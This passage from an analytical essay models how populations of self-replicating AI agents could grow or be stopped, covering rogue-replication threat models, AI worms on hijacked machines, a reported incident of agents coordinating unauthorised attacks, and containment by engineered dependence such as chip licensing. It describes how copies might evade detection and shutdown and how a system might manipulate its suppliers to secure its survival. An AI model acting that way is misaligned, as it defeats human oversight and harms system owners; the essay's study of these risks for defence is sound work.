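The length of an attempt matters because a copy can disappear before it finishes reproducing. Palisade compares an installation time of up to an hour with the ten days that companies typically need to notice an intrusion. If defenders remove an intruder as soon as they notice it, and are equally likely to notice it at any time, a copy has only about a 0.3 per cent chance of disappearing in a given hour. With κ = 1, the population would then grow even if one attempt in 300 succeeded. But that hour doesn't include the search for a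 suitable machine, which is the likely bottleneck. If the search takes a week, about 38 per cent of copies disappear during each attempt, so about 38 per cent of attempts have to succeed for the population to grow.

Nobody knows the real values of q and μ. Palisade's success rates are a poor guide to q because the targets were deliberately weakened, and they provide no estimate of μ because nobody was trying to remove the copies.

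### When a large group can grow and a small one cannot

Group size starts to matter if the members help each other. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. Ecologists call it a strong Allee effect when cooperation matters so much that a population shrinks when it is below a certain size and grows when it is larger.

To include cooperation, Crawley and Tanaka replace q with p(N), the chance that a joint attempt by all N members succeeds:

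τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ].

They treat an attempt as a search through a branching set of possible actions. Searching one level deeper solves a fixed share of the cases that are still unsolved, but it also multiplies the work by a fixed factor. As a result, every doubling of the work reduces the remaining chance of failure by the same percentage. If the useful work grows in proportion to the number of members, then

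p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁)N^(−β),

where p₁ is the success rate of one member alone and β measures how much the group gains from collaboration.

With invented values of κ = 1, μ = 0.3, p₁ = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the formula becomes p(N) = 1 − 0.9N^(−0.1). Doubling the group reduces its chance of failure by only about 7 per cent, but that is enough to create a threshold.

| Members | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | Expected additions | Expected losses |
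|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 30% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 39% | 20 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 549 | 300 |

The critical size is where p(N) equals μ/κ:

N = (0.9/0.7)¹⁰ ≈ 12.

A group of five shrinks and a group of fifty grows, although the individual members are equally capable in both.

This could mislead a company that tests only small groups. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10 per cent of the time, but a group needs a 20 per cent success rate to grow. With β at 0.035, every group the laboratory tested would shrink, but a group of more than about 463 agents would grow. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity-related tasks cover groups of no more than 16. Crawley and Tanaka therefore want companies to increase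 the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and to measure how the group's abilities change.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can cooperate in this way without being asked to. OpenAI's agents set up a message board inside the company's systems, where they shared what they had learned about security weaknesses and coordinated unauthorised attacks. OpenAI had started these agents itself, so the incident is not evidence of replication.

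### Assumptions that may fail

Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy model and do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold. The critical size is very sensitive to β, which nobody has measured for the task of adding members. In the invented example, halving β raises the critical size from 12 to about 152. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning each agent did. The critical size in the 16-agent illustration ranges from about 90 to 1,800 across those values. Each fit rests on only three data points, so it is weak evidence about groups of hundreds.

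The assumption about the gain from a success seems even more doubtful. In the model, one joint success lets every member add κ others, so a group of 1,000 gains a hundred times as much from it as a group of ten. That would make sense if the group found a password to an enormous pool of machines. But if it broke into one server with room for ten copies, a population of 1,000 in the invented example would gain at most ten members that week and lose 300, so large groups would be the ones that shrink.

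Copies that spread from machine to machine eventually run out of new machines, even when the pool is large. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a program that uses an open-weight model to work out how to enter each machine it finds, and released it on an isolated test network of 33 machines. On average it spread to more than half of them in a week, but it slowed as it ran out of easy targets. Every machine had a known weakness and none had antivirus software or an active firewall, so easy targets would be much less common on the real internet.

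Members can also hinder each other. In a variant of the 16-agent illustration, the burden of coordination eventually exceeds what extra members contribute, and the population grows only when it has between about 760 and 2,610 members.

The model assumes a constant loss rate, but the real rate could rise or fall. It could rise because a bigger population is easier to notice. If weekly losses in the invented example rose by one percentage point for every 20 members, growth would stop at about 415 members. But the rate could also fall, because defenders tend to find the most conspicuous copies first. Suppose half the copies have a 50 per cent chance of removal each week and the other half a 10 per cent chance. The average is 30 per cent at first, but after five weeks without additions it falls to about 12 per cent, because most of the remaining copies are well hidden. If these copies also pass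 on what makes them hard to find, the whole population becomes harder to remove. *The AI Risk Spectrum* predicts that the same pressure will favour copies that earn money more efficiently.

A defender may also eliminate identical copies all at once by finding a flaw they share. If the chance of this were 5 per cent each week, a population would have about a 7 per cent chance of lasting a year (0.95⁵²), however fast it grew.

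### What cutting off an input does

A supplier who withholds something the copies need can raise μ by stopping existing copies, lower κ by leaving less room for new ones, or lower the chance that an attempt succeeds. In the invented example with collaboration, raising μ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the critical size from 12 to about 357. Lowering κ from 1 to 0.6 has the same effect, because the critical size depends on μ and κ only through their ratio. If κ falls to μ or below, no population can grow, however capable the copies are.

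After such a change, a growing population of 100 would start to shrink, but a population of 1,000 would already be above the new threshold and would keep growing, though more slowly. A cut-off that would have been enough in one month may therefore be too weak a few months later.

How much a cut-off achieves depends on whether the copies share a supplier. If 1,000 agents all use one company's model through the same account, cancelling that account raises μ to 1. If the agents have stolen the passwords of 50 customers, the company has to find all 50 accounts, and it may hesitate to block innocent customers. But the agents still use the company's model for every step, so all their requests pass through its servers, where it can look for patterns.

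A weight-based replicator has no such supplier. Guan and colleagues point out that an AI company's usual safeguards, such as refusing or rate-limiting requests, do not apply to their program. Defenders have to deal with each machine separately, and many owners of household devices would never know anything was wrong.

Even if defenders prevented every new installation, existing copies could last for years. At a loss rate of 30 per cent a week, 1,000 copies would take about 23 weeks to fall to one. At 2 per cent a week, which might be more realistic for devices that nobody maintains, they would take more than six and a half years.

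Scattered copies can still depend on each other. In Guan and colleagues' design, machines too weak to run the model send their queries to hijacked machines with powerful processors. Each powerful machine can serve others, so removing one does not stop the rest. But powerful machines are much rarer than ordinary devices, and defenders who concentrated on them could leave most of the population unable to do anything new. The experiment doesn't show how well the population would withstand this, because in the main runs the researchers supplied the model from a shared pool of processors and tested separately whether the program could install it.

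### METR's threat model

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), by the team that became METR, described this kind of population before any model could create one. In its scenario, an AI system makes money, perhaps through freelance work or cybercrime, and spends it on computing power. The system might not have to escape from its developer or steal its own weights, since the weights might already be available to it. Its copies could use the money to multiply, run faster, fine-tune themselves, improve their scaffolds and possibly train better successors. The team thought large numbers of copies outside human control would make it much harder to put an upper limit on the harm, because even a crude attack can be serious on a large enough scale.

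In 2024 METR developed this idea into a threat model it called rogue replication. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, METR treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Such agents would need a way to hold and spend money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that an AI system that can obtain cryptocurrency can in effect obtain any kind of resource, because cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services. Some tests of self-replication therefore check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet.

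A population of copies that pays for its own processors can grow only if it earns more than it spends. Suppose a copy earns $2 an hour and pays $1.50 an hour for a processor, about what the smaller models in Palisade's tests would cost to run. At 50 cents an hour, it needs about three months to save the first month's rent for a second copy, roughly $1,100. In the population model, τ is then three months, and the copy has to go undetected for all that time to add one member.

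Shutting down a growing population of copies might be hard because they could rent processors in many countries, under different names, from companies that vary widely in how strictly they check customers. The copies might also divide into groups that share no accounts or passwords, so that finding one group would not lead investigators to the next. Nobody is in charge of all the networks involved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes this lack of authority central to its account of rogue replication, in which a population outlives the task it was deployed for and no party can enforce a shutdown everywhere. The organisation that first deployed the agents might believe it had retired them, while people could still trace the agents' actions back to it.

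### Cost, detection and competition

Critics of the threat model doubt that such a population could support itself. Lawful companies would sell the same work, and they would have cheaper hardware and no need to hide. Competition would push the price down towards the cost of running a model. If the copy in the example could earn only $1.60 an hour, it would need 15 months instead of three to save for a second copy. Most copies would probably be caught or run out of work before then.

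This objection is strong against a population that works honestly and pays rent, but much weaker against one that steals. Guan and colleagues note that a worm running on stolen processors costs its attacker nothing for each extra machine. The worm's difficulty is avoiding detection, since owners have a reason to look for an intruder that uses their electricity and slows down their machines.

The critics' other main argument is that a growing population would be detected. A population that spent millions of dollars on processors would look like a large criminal organisation and attract the same attention. Splitting into separate groups would help it to hide but, judging by the population model, could also stop it growing. If 1,000 members in the invented example split into 100 groups of ten that shared nothing, each group would be below the critical size of 12 and would tend to shrink. To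 grow, the groups would have to communicate, which would give investigators something to follow, or each would have to be larger and easier to notice.

Some critics add that rogue copies would fall behind because leading companies have far more processors for improving their models, and that defenders could use those better models to hunt the copies down. They also see a greater danger in misaligned AI that people deliberately use for sensitive tasks than in AI running at the edges of the internet. Both points seem right while AI development continues at full speed. But rogue copies could be a nuisance without keeping up with the best models, and they might go on improving if companies or governments paused development for safety reasons. The critics answer that any government able to enforce a pause could also restrict the copies. That may be too optimistic, because a company with staff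 and a known address is much easier to regulate than software on thousands of unknown machines.

Several parts of the threat model have become more realistic since 2024. Open-weight models have copied themselves in tests, and Guan and colleagues' program both spread and used hijacked hardware. The economic part has much less support, because these experiments did not require copies to earn money or survive active defenders. The critics' arguments therefore still hold for a large population that pays for itself, but they are less reassuring about a smaller one that runs on stolen or neglected machines.

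### Removing the last copies

Switching off an AI system is an effective safeguard when people know which equipment it runs on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this works only if people recognise the danger in time, can reach the machines, and can stop them without creating a worse hazard. A population in a few data centres may meet all these conditions. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down data centres as relatively straightforward, but says it is unclear whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers. It suggests further research into options such as turning off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. A blackout would stop the copies in the affected area, but it would also cut power to hospitals there. Copies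 elsewhere would keep running, and the stopped copies might resume when the power returned if their machines restarted automatically.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) discusses two less drastic ideas, both proposed by Vermeer in 2025. One is an AI system that would raise μ by finding and removing rogue copies. To be effective, it would probably need as much freedom as the copies, so people would have to trust it not to become a similar problem. The other is "digital vermin", harmless programs that would lower κ by quickly occupying spare computing power that rogue copies could otherwise use. Vermeer was unsure whether these programs could compete with a capable rogue AI.

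Defenders may not need to find every copy. If a population depends on collaboration, as in the invented example, removing 99.9 per cent of 10,000 members leaves ten, too few to grow. Removing only 99 per cent leaves 100, which could grow back to 10,000 in about 20 weeks if nothing else has changed. A population whose members succeed independently is much harder to eliminate. With a 40 per cent success rate and 30 per cent losses, ten survivors would recover about 94 per cent of the time.

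It would also be hard to know when every copy was gone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that surviving copies would probably stay hidden, while people would be under pressure to reconnect the systems they had turned off. Replacing all the affected computers and network equipment would give nearly complete confidence, but according to the paper, nobody would accept the cost unless the damage was already close to existential. Even then, if the model was open-weight, anyone who had kept its weights on a private disk could start the population again.

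## Dependence built in as a means of control, and what it costs

A designer could try to build a self-reproducing AI system so that it and all its descendants need something that only a responsible supplier provides. Every copy would then stop by itself when its supplies ran out, and nobody would have to find the last hidden one. This would work even if the link to a machine were broken, whereas an ordinary off switch fails if the message to stop doesn't get through.

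In Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", which Freitas and Merkle quote in their book on replicating machines, automatic factories go on using up the Earth's minerals after a war because the survivors cannot tell them it is over. If the factories had needed a new instruction every month to keep running, the same failure of communication would have shut them down and cut off any goods the survivors still got from them.

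### Broadcast instructions and artificial vitamins

Researchers in molecular nanotechnology hoped to build tiny machines that would assemble products atom by atom and also copy themselves. Nobody has built one, so the safeguards the researchers proposed exist only as designs.

One safeguard is to keep the plans out of the machines that replicate. Von Neumann's machine and NASA's lunar factory both carried a complete set of plans. In the broadcast architecture, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, the plans stay in a central computer, which sends instructions to many simple constructors while they work. Only the constructors replicate. A constructor can build another by following the instructions, but neither has the plans, so the offspring needs the broadcast just as its parent did. Living cells work in a similar way. The nucleus sends messenger molecules to as many as ten million ribosomes,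 which need those molecules to make proteins.

Another safeguard is to withhold a material that the machines need to reproduce. The lunar designers accepted a need for imported "vitamins" to save money, but a nanotechnologist could create such a need on purpose. The assembler that Freitas and Merkle designed can make hydrocarbon products without any vitamin, but to build another assembler it needs 30 atoms each of silicon and tin for the new machine's tool tips. By limiting or cutting off the supply of these elements, the operator could cap the number of new machines or stop their production without interrupting the existing machines' other work.

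In February 1999 the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, helped run a workshop in California that drafted guidelines for the field. The guidelines say that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment, and that developers should discourage evolution. The two principles support each other, since a lineage that can evolve might lose the dependence that confines it. The guidelines also recommend encrypting a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error makes the whole plan unusable and ends that line. Without encryption, an error may change only one part and leave a working variant. Other recommendations include termination dates and audit trails.

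The guidelines were voluntary. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought them "a bit too cautious", while Freitas and Merkle, who helped to write them, also wanted laws against any replicator that could evolve or compete with living things for resources. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, a later revision, argues that manufacturers do not need self-contained replicators and could instead build factories from specialised machines, each of which would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket" if removed. Jacobstein also concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most built-in controls, so the controls protect much better against accidents than against someone who sets out to build a replicator without them.

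### Bacteria that need a man-made nutrient

Biologists have built this kind of dependence into living replicators and measured how often it fails. In the early days of gene cloning, they used χ1776, an *E. coli* strain that could not make certain nutrients. *Recent advances in synthetic biosafety* calls this strategy "addiction" and compares it to the dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park*, which cannot make the amino acid lysine. The strategy's weakness is that many other organisms make the same nutrients. *Synthetic biology approaches to biological containment* notes that both the nutrients and the genes for making them can turn up in the natural environment.

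Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues (2015), in *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, made *E. coli* depend instead on bipA, a synthetic amino acid that bacteria cannot find in nature. Cells build their proteins from amino acids, so a cell whose essential proteins require bipA dies without it. The work had four main steps:

1. The researchers started with a strain whose genetic code had one spare "word". They gave it the machinery to read that word as an instruction to insert bipA.
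2. A computer model searched 13,564 positions inside 112 essential proteins for places where bipA would fit tightly and a natural amino acid would leave the protein unstable.
3. The researchers edited the most promising genes and tested the cells with and without bipA.
4. They combined the best redesigned proteins in one strain.

For the last step, they chose proteins that tolerated different substitutes. One could work with leucine in place of bipA but not with tryptophan, and the other with tryptophan but not with leucine. A mutation that inserted either natural amino acid would therefore restore the function of only one protein.

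The two best strains produced no detectable escapees in 14 days without bipA, in a test that could have detected about one in 450 billion cells. A strain that needed one natural nutrient produced about one escapee per 110 million cells in a week, and making it need a second hardly changed the rate. The strain that needed one natural nutrient would just have met the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) limit, which *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch* gives as one escapee per 100 million cells.

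### How bacteria escape

That strain's low escape rate was misleading. When Mandell and colleagues grew it in a broth containing the remains of dead bacteria, it got enough of the missing nutrient to multiply exponentially, while the strains that needed bipA did not grow. A laboratory escape rate measures escape by mutation in a medium that lacks the nutrient. It doesn't measure whether the nutrient is available where the organism might end up.

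Mutations also let some cells survive without bipA. Before the final improvements, the researchers sequenced eleven of these escapees: four from each of two strains with one redesigned protein, and three from a strain that combined both proteins. Seven of them, including all three from the combined strain, had damage to the same gene, whose product clears away misfolded proteins. Without that product, the cells could survive on faulty versions of the proteins that were supposed to need bipA. In the combined strain, a single mutation had therefore weakened both safeguards. The researchers then made the machinery that inserts bipA less active when bipA is absent, and they detected no escapees afterwards.

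In a design with several safeguards, each one adds less protection if a single change can remove more than one of them. If a lineage has a one-in-a-million chance of losing each of two needs, and the losses are independent, its chance of losing both is one in a trillion. But if there is also a one-in-ten-million chance that a single change removes both, the second safeguard makes the lineage only about ten times safer than one safeguard alone, instead of a million times.

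The other four sequenced escapees shared a different mutation, which had no effect on growth while bipA was available. Such a change can spread through a well-supplied population and go unnoticed until the supplier withholds the nutrient.

Bacteria can also take up DNA from their neighbours, and a normal copy of a redesigned gene would end the dependence on bipA for that gene. Mandell and colleagues spread the redesigned genes around the genome to make this kind of escape harder. After 50 minutes of mating with ordinary *E. coli*, every escapee from the strains with several redesigned genes had ordinary DNA at all 23 places they checked. Such an escapee has nearly turned back into a normal bacterium, so it has probably lost any engineered ability that made people want to contain it.

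The size of the population also matters. A litre of dense culture can contain about a trillion cells. At the NIH limit, that would mean

10¹² × 10⁻⁸ = 10,000

escapees per litre. At the best strains' detection limit there could still be about two per litre, or more than 20,000 in an industrial tank of 10,000 litres. The true number might be zero, but the test was too small to show it. A smaller test rules out even less. *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes* reports 18 strains that need the drug theophylline, with average escape rates of roughly 2 to 29 per million cells, but most of these figures are simply the lowest rate the test could detect.

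A few escapees may do little harm if they are weak. Ordinary *E. coli* overtook escapees from one of Mandell and colleagues' two-protein strains within eight hours, although the escapees started with 100 times as many cells. The escapees might do better where there are no healthy competitors.

Kill switches, which make a cell produce a poison under the wrong conditions, have tended to contain bacteria less well. The poison harms the cell, so selection favours mutants that no longer make it. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* concludes that if a single gene controls such a switch, mutants will almost certainly escape in a population large enough to treat a field. *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* describes a hybrid in which the cell needs a synthetic amino acid to make the antidote to a poison. About one cell division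 in 71,000 produced an escapee.

A need that burdens the organism little while supplies last should be more stable. Kunjapur and colleagues reported in 2021 that dependence on a synthetic nutrient survived continuous evolution, but according to *Keeping bacteria under lock and key* (2021), they still had to find out whether it would last in the environment. Some replicators may be too dangerous for any such method. JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* finds no containment strategy that would offset the risks of hypothetical bacteria made of mirror-image molecules, and recommends preventing anyone from creating them.

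### Models that stay on their makers' servers

AI companies already use something like the broadcast architecture when they keep a model's weights on their own servers and let agents elsewhere send it requests. If an agent copies only its scaffold, the copy still needs the company's model. Rewriting the scaffold doesn't remove that dependence as long as the successor uses the same model. A successor can do without the company's model if it runs on other weights, as when Claude installed Qwen in Palisade's tests.

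This makes hosting a strong control over exact copies and a weaker one over successors. Its strength depends on how much ability a lineage would lose by switching from the hosted model to one that anyone can download. The control ends for good if the company publishes the hosted model's weights.

### Chips that need renewed permission

A proposal called offline licensing would build the dependence into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a cryptographic key that unlocks a chip for a set amount of computing. Once the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows down until its operator obtains another key.

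The limit would apply to every program on the chip, so no change to a system's weights or scaffold would remove it. An exact copy and a completely redesigned successor would both inherit it for as long as they ran on licensed chips. In this respect a licence resembles a vitamin, although it would restrict all the chip's work, including work unrelated to AI systems copying themselves.

How tightly a licence controls a lineage depends on what it counts. Suppose each one allows 10²¹ operations. A data-centre chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would use it up in

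10²¹ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. Training even the small Qwen3-0.6B, at about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, would take 130 licences. But running a model takes only about two operations per weight for each token. A copy of a 27-billion-weight model could write about 18.5 billion tokens on one licence, which at 50 tokens a second would last nearly 12 years. A licence of this kind would therefore hold back the training of new models far more than the running of existing copies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also mentions counting memory transfers. That would restrict running copies more, because a chip that answers one request at a time has to read all of a model's weights for every token.

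*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimated that an update to built-in software could add a basic version to existing chips within a year, if the chips had certain common security features. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes including the feature in future chips, which would probably require regulation or a treaty. It calls this a pause button because governments or international bodies could halt large computations on chips they had already allowed companies to install.

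### Credentials that expire

Expiring logins are routine in computing, and a company can give them to AI agents without new hardware. They resemble the termination dates in the Foresight guidelines, except that the company can renew the logins.

Suppose an agent's login to a cloud service expires at noon. A copy it makes at 11.55 has the same login and loses access five minutes later. A successor also inherits the deadline if it needs the service and has no login of its own. But the expiry only cuts off access to the service, so a successor that runs its own weights on its own machine would keep running.

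The company's control over the copies depends on who can issue their logins. If each copy has to apply to the company for a login, the company can count the copies and refuse some of them. If the parent agent can issue logins to its offspring, they depend on the parent, and the company has to act through it.

All these AI controls might also fail differently from the biological ones. A bacterium loses its dependence by accident, and only that cell and its descendants escape. An agent that can plan might look for a substitute and pass it to every other member of the lineage at once. Low escape rates in bacteria are therefore weak evidence about AI. As with bacteria, testing an AI successor's dependence requires withholding the input, because the successor could stop needing it without any visible change while the supply continues.

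### What the supplier gains

Whoever can stop a lineage can also set the terms on which it continues. A company that renewed a lineage's licences each month could demand that the systems favour its products or pass on their users' data. By controlling one input, the company would gain power over much of what the lineage does and over the people who use it.

Suppose a city pays $2 million a year for AI systems, and switching suppliers would cost $5 million. The current supplier could add nearly $5 million in extra charges before switching became cheaper. If the city then built successors around the same service, switching would cost even more, and the supplier could raise its charges further. The supplier could do this even if engineers had built in the dependence purely for safety.

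Built-in dependence can serve commercial interests as well as safety. *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch* notes that containment could also protect companies' proprietary strains. The Foresight guidelines recommend encryption partly to discourage piracy. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests that licensing might let chip makers sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. Those customers would own chips that a foreign regulator could disable.

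The safeguard also assumes that the supplier is responsible, and people disagree about who is. The Foresight guidelines would restrict the means of molecular manufacturing, where possible, to "responsible actors" who had agreed to follow the guidelines. Jacobstein admits that countries would struggle to agree on which of them are "responsible members" of the international community.

Making it easy to change suppliers, the usual remedy for a supplier with too much power over its customers, would undermine the safeguard, because no single supplier could then stop a lineage. A better remedy is to limit the grounds for refusal. An independent body that sells no AI could renew licences automatically unless it found a specific hazard, such as copies running without their owner's permission. It could then stop a dangerous lineage but would have less opportunity to bargain over renewals. Much would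 depend on how the rules defined a hazard. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would let those in charge refuse a renewal because of risk, legal status or failure to follow safety rules, which leaves a good deal to their judgement.

### One supply for every descendant

A built-in dependence gives every system in a lineage the same point of failure. If the systems need signed licences to run, for example, a thief who stole the signing key could keep a dangerous lineage running or threaten to cut off a useful one. If the supplier lost the key or went bankrupt, every descendant would eventually stop, however well it was working.

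One remedy is to divide control of the supply. Suppose three independent bodies vote on each renewal. Each has a 10 per cent chance of approving a renewal it should refuse, through theft, bribery or error, and a 10 per cent chance of failing to approve one it should grant.

| Rule for renewal | Chance of a wrongful renewal | Chance of a wrongful cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 10% | 10% |
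| Any one of three is enough | 27% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27% |

The two-of-three rule does better than a single body on both counts. It also prevents any single member from threatening a customer with a cut-off, which weakens the supplier's bargaining power. But the figures assume that the bodies fail independently. If all three used the same software or answered to the same government, one failure could affect them all, much as one mutation weakened both safeguards in Mandell and colleagues' bacteria.

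Longer licences make accidental outages less harmful. If licences last L days and their expiry dates are evenly spread, an outage of d days stops a fraction d/L of the chips. A three-day outage would stop 10 per cent of chips with 30-day licences, but nearly 43 per cent of chips with seven-day ones. Longer licences also make a deliberate cut-off slower. With 30-day licences, some chips could run for up to 30 days after the decision, and a growing population might pass a critical size in that time.

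### A system with a reason to secure its supply

A capable system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to keep running. If its supply depends on one decision-maker, it also has a reason to influence that decision-maker. It might make itself indispensable, mislead the supplier about the risks, or favour customers who would object to a cut-off, and some of this would be hard to distinguish from good service.

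The evidence that current systems would behave this way is limited. The models that Meinke and colleagues tested tried to copy themselves only in situations designed to elicit this behaviour. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model will try to influence the people who renew its licence.

Every AI system needs processors and power, so it already has a motive to influence the people who supply them. Engineered dependence may make that influence more rewarding, since persuading one licensing officer could secure the whole lineage's supply. The supplier could reduce this risk by leaving renewal decisions to people who have no contact with the system and do not rely on it for information. Dividing control between two bodies would also help, because the system would have to influence both. Neither measure would be enough if the same lineage advised everyone involved, which could easily happen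 if governments used it widely.

Predictable renewals might also help. Kill switches fail partly because bacteria benefit from losing them, whereas bacteria that depend on a nutrient have less to gain from escaping that dependence if the nutrient is reliably supplied. Similarly, a system that could count on renewal unless it broke a clear rule would have less to gain from securing another supply than one whose renewal was decided arbitrarily every month. Predictable renewals would not reduce this incentive for a system that intended to break the rule.

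### When people come to rely on the lineage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system escaping. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. Companies need workers, for example, and governments need taxpayers. If AI does more of the work, this need weakens. Voting and consumer choice, which are more deliberate forms of control, may also become less effective. These effects could reinforce each other, since economic power shapes politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence could become permanent.

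Building machines to depend on their suppliers does not make those suppliers depend on the rest of society. If a few companies supplied the systems that did most of a country's work, the country would rely on the companies more each year, while the companies would need fewer of its people as employees. The companies could still stop the machines, but the public might have little influence over when they did.

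However, engineered dependence does not cause this problem. If every office ran its own copy of an open-weight model, AI could replace just as many workers, and nobody could stop all the copies. Freitas and Merkle point out that civilisation already depends completely on replicators, including crops, farm animals and yeast, and has managed them successfully. This is good evidence that people can rely on things that reproduce, but weaker evidence that they can rely on a few suppliers, because no company can stop all the world's wheat from growing.

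Reliance also makes the safeguard harder to use. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day, processes them with AI, and has only enough staff to handle 200 a day without it. If the supplier stops the systems for 30 days because of a safety problem, 24,000 claims pile up. If the office can then process 1,200 claims a day, it needs another 120 days to clear the backlog. With enough staff for 600 claims a day, the backlog would be 12,000 and would take 60 days to clear. A supplier or government would probably hesitate much longer to stop the systems in the first case, even if the danger were the same.

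Governments could therefore require essential services to keep trained staff and a backup system from an unrelated supplier, and to practise working without the main system. Regular practice would show whether an office could still cope without it, much as withholding bipA showed whether the bacteria still needed it. But spare staff cost money every year, and an office under pressure to cut spending might let them go long before anyone had to switch the main system off.

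## Rules for systems that copy themselves or build successors

Engineers can make an AI system depend on a supplier, but almost no rules require them to. Since 2017, scientists and governments have called for limits on AI systems that copy or improve themselves, but their statements are not binding. The leading AI companies wrote similar limits into their safety policies and then loosened or removed them. The laws now in force apply mainly to developers of very large models.

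### From strict control to human permission

Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) calls for "strict safety and control measures" on AI systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. It does not call for a ban, and it covers only systems designed for this purpose, so it might not cover a coding agent that turned out to be able to copy itself.

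The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, went much further in Beijing in March 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would rule out any AI system that could copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The scientists wanted governments to register the most powerful models, and developers to prove that their systems would not cross the line. They presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

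Two months later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed on a weaker text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China was not among them. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by replicating "without explicit human approval or permission", but they did not call for a ban on models with this ability. The UK government presented the statement as the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but the declaration from that summit contained no thresholds.

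Later proposals mostly kept the weaker condition. The World Economic Forum (2025) gave "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of behaviour to prohibit. An open letter described in *Global call for AI red lines* urged governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026, and suggested a ban on autonomous replication as one possibility. As of October 2026, governments had not agreed on any limits. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) includes loss of control among seven areas for red lines, but notes that its specific proposals do not represent full consensus among the participants.

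### What "approval and assistance" would require

A rule requiring approval lets a system copy itself unaided, as long as it gets approval first. A rule requiring assistance is stricter, because the system must be unable to make the copy without people. Every copy and successor is also an AI system, so the same rule applies to it. The Beijing scientists were therefore asking that every generation depend on people to contribute something to the next, indefinitely. This dependence would hold back even a system that did not ask for approval or ignored a refusal.

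Whether a system complies with the rule depends on what counts as assistance. If supplying electricity is enough, every AI system today complies, including one that spreads across hijacked computers whose owners unknowingly pay for the power. If people have to help deliberately each time, the open-weight model that broke into three machines in a row and copied itself to each has already broken the rule, since nobody helped it after the first prompt. The second reading is surely closer to what the scientists meant. It would also forbid an AI system that could build a better successor by itself, which some companies are trying to create.

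The wording also doesn't specify whose approval is needed, so a criminal who deliberately launched a replicator and helped it along would arguably satisfy it. It exempts successors clearly less capable than their parent, although thousands of small models on stolen devices could do a lot of damage. And human help can become a formality. If a lineage makes 500 copies a day and one person spends eight hours approving them, each copy gets less than a minute of attention.

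### What the companies promised

Anthropic built its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, on "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, the company would need stronger safeguards and would pause if it could not put them in place. One of the triggers was autonomous replication and adaptation.

In October 2024, five months after the Seoul statement, Anthropic downgraded this trigger to a "checkpoint". A model reaches the checkpoint when it can do a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching it leads to further testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but no longer makes stronger safeguards compulsory. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) explains in its change log that the company set the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the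 threats. Anthropic had since concluded that replication at the level it first had in mind did not justify the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, also drops the checkpoint and mentions replication only in its record of past changes. Two of the four remaining thresholds concern successors instead. One applies to AI systems that a company relies on so heavily that they could sabotage its work, for instance by manipulating how it trains their successors. The other applies to AI that greatly speeds up research, including research on AI itself.

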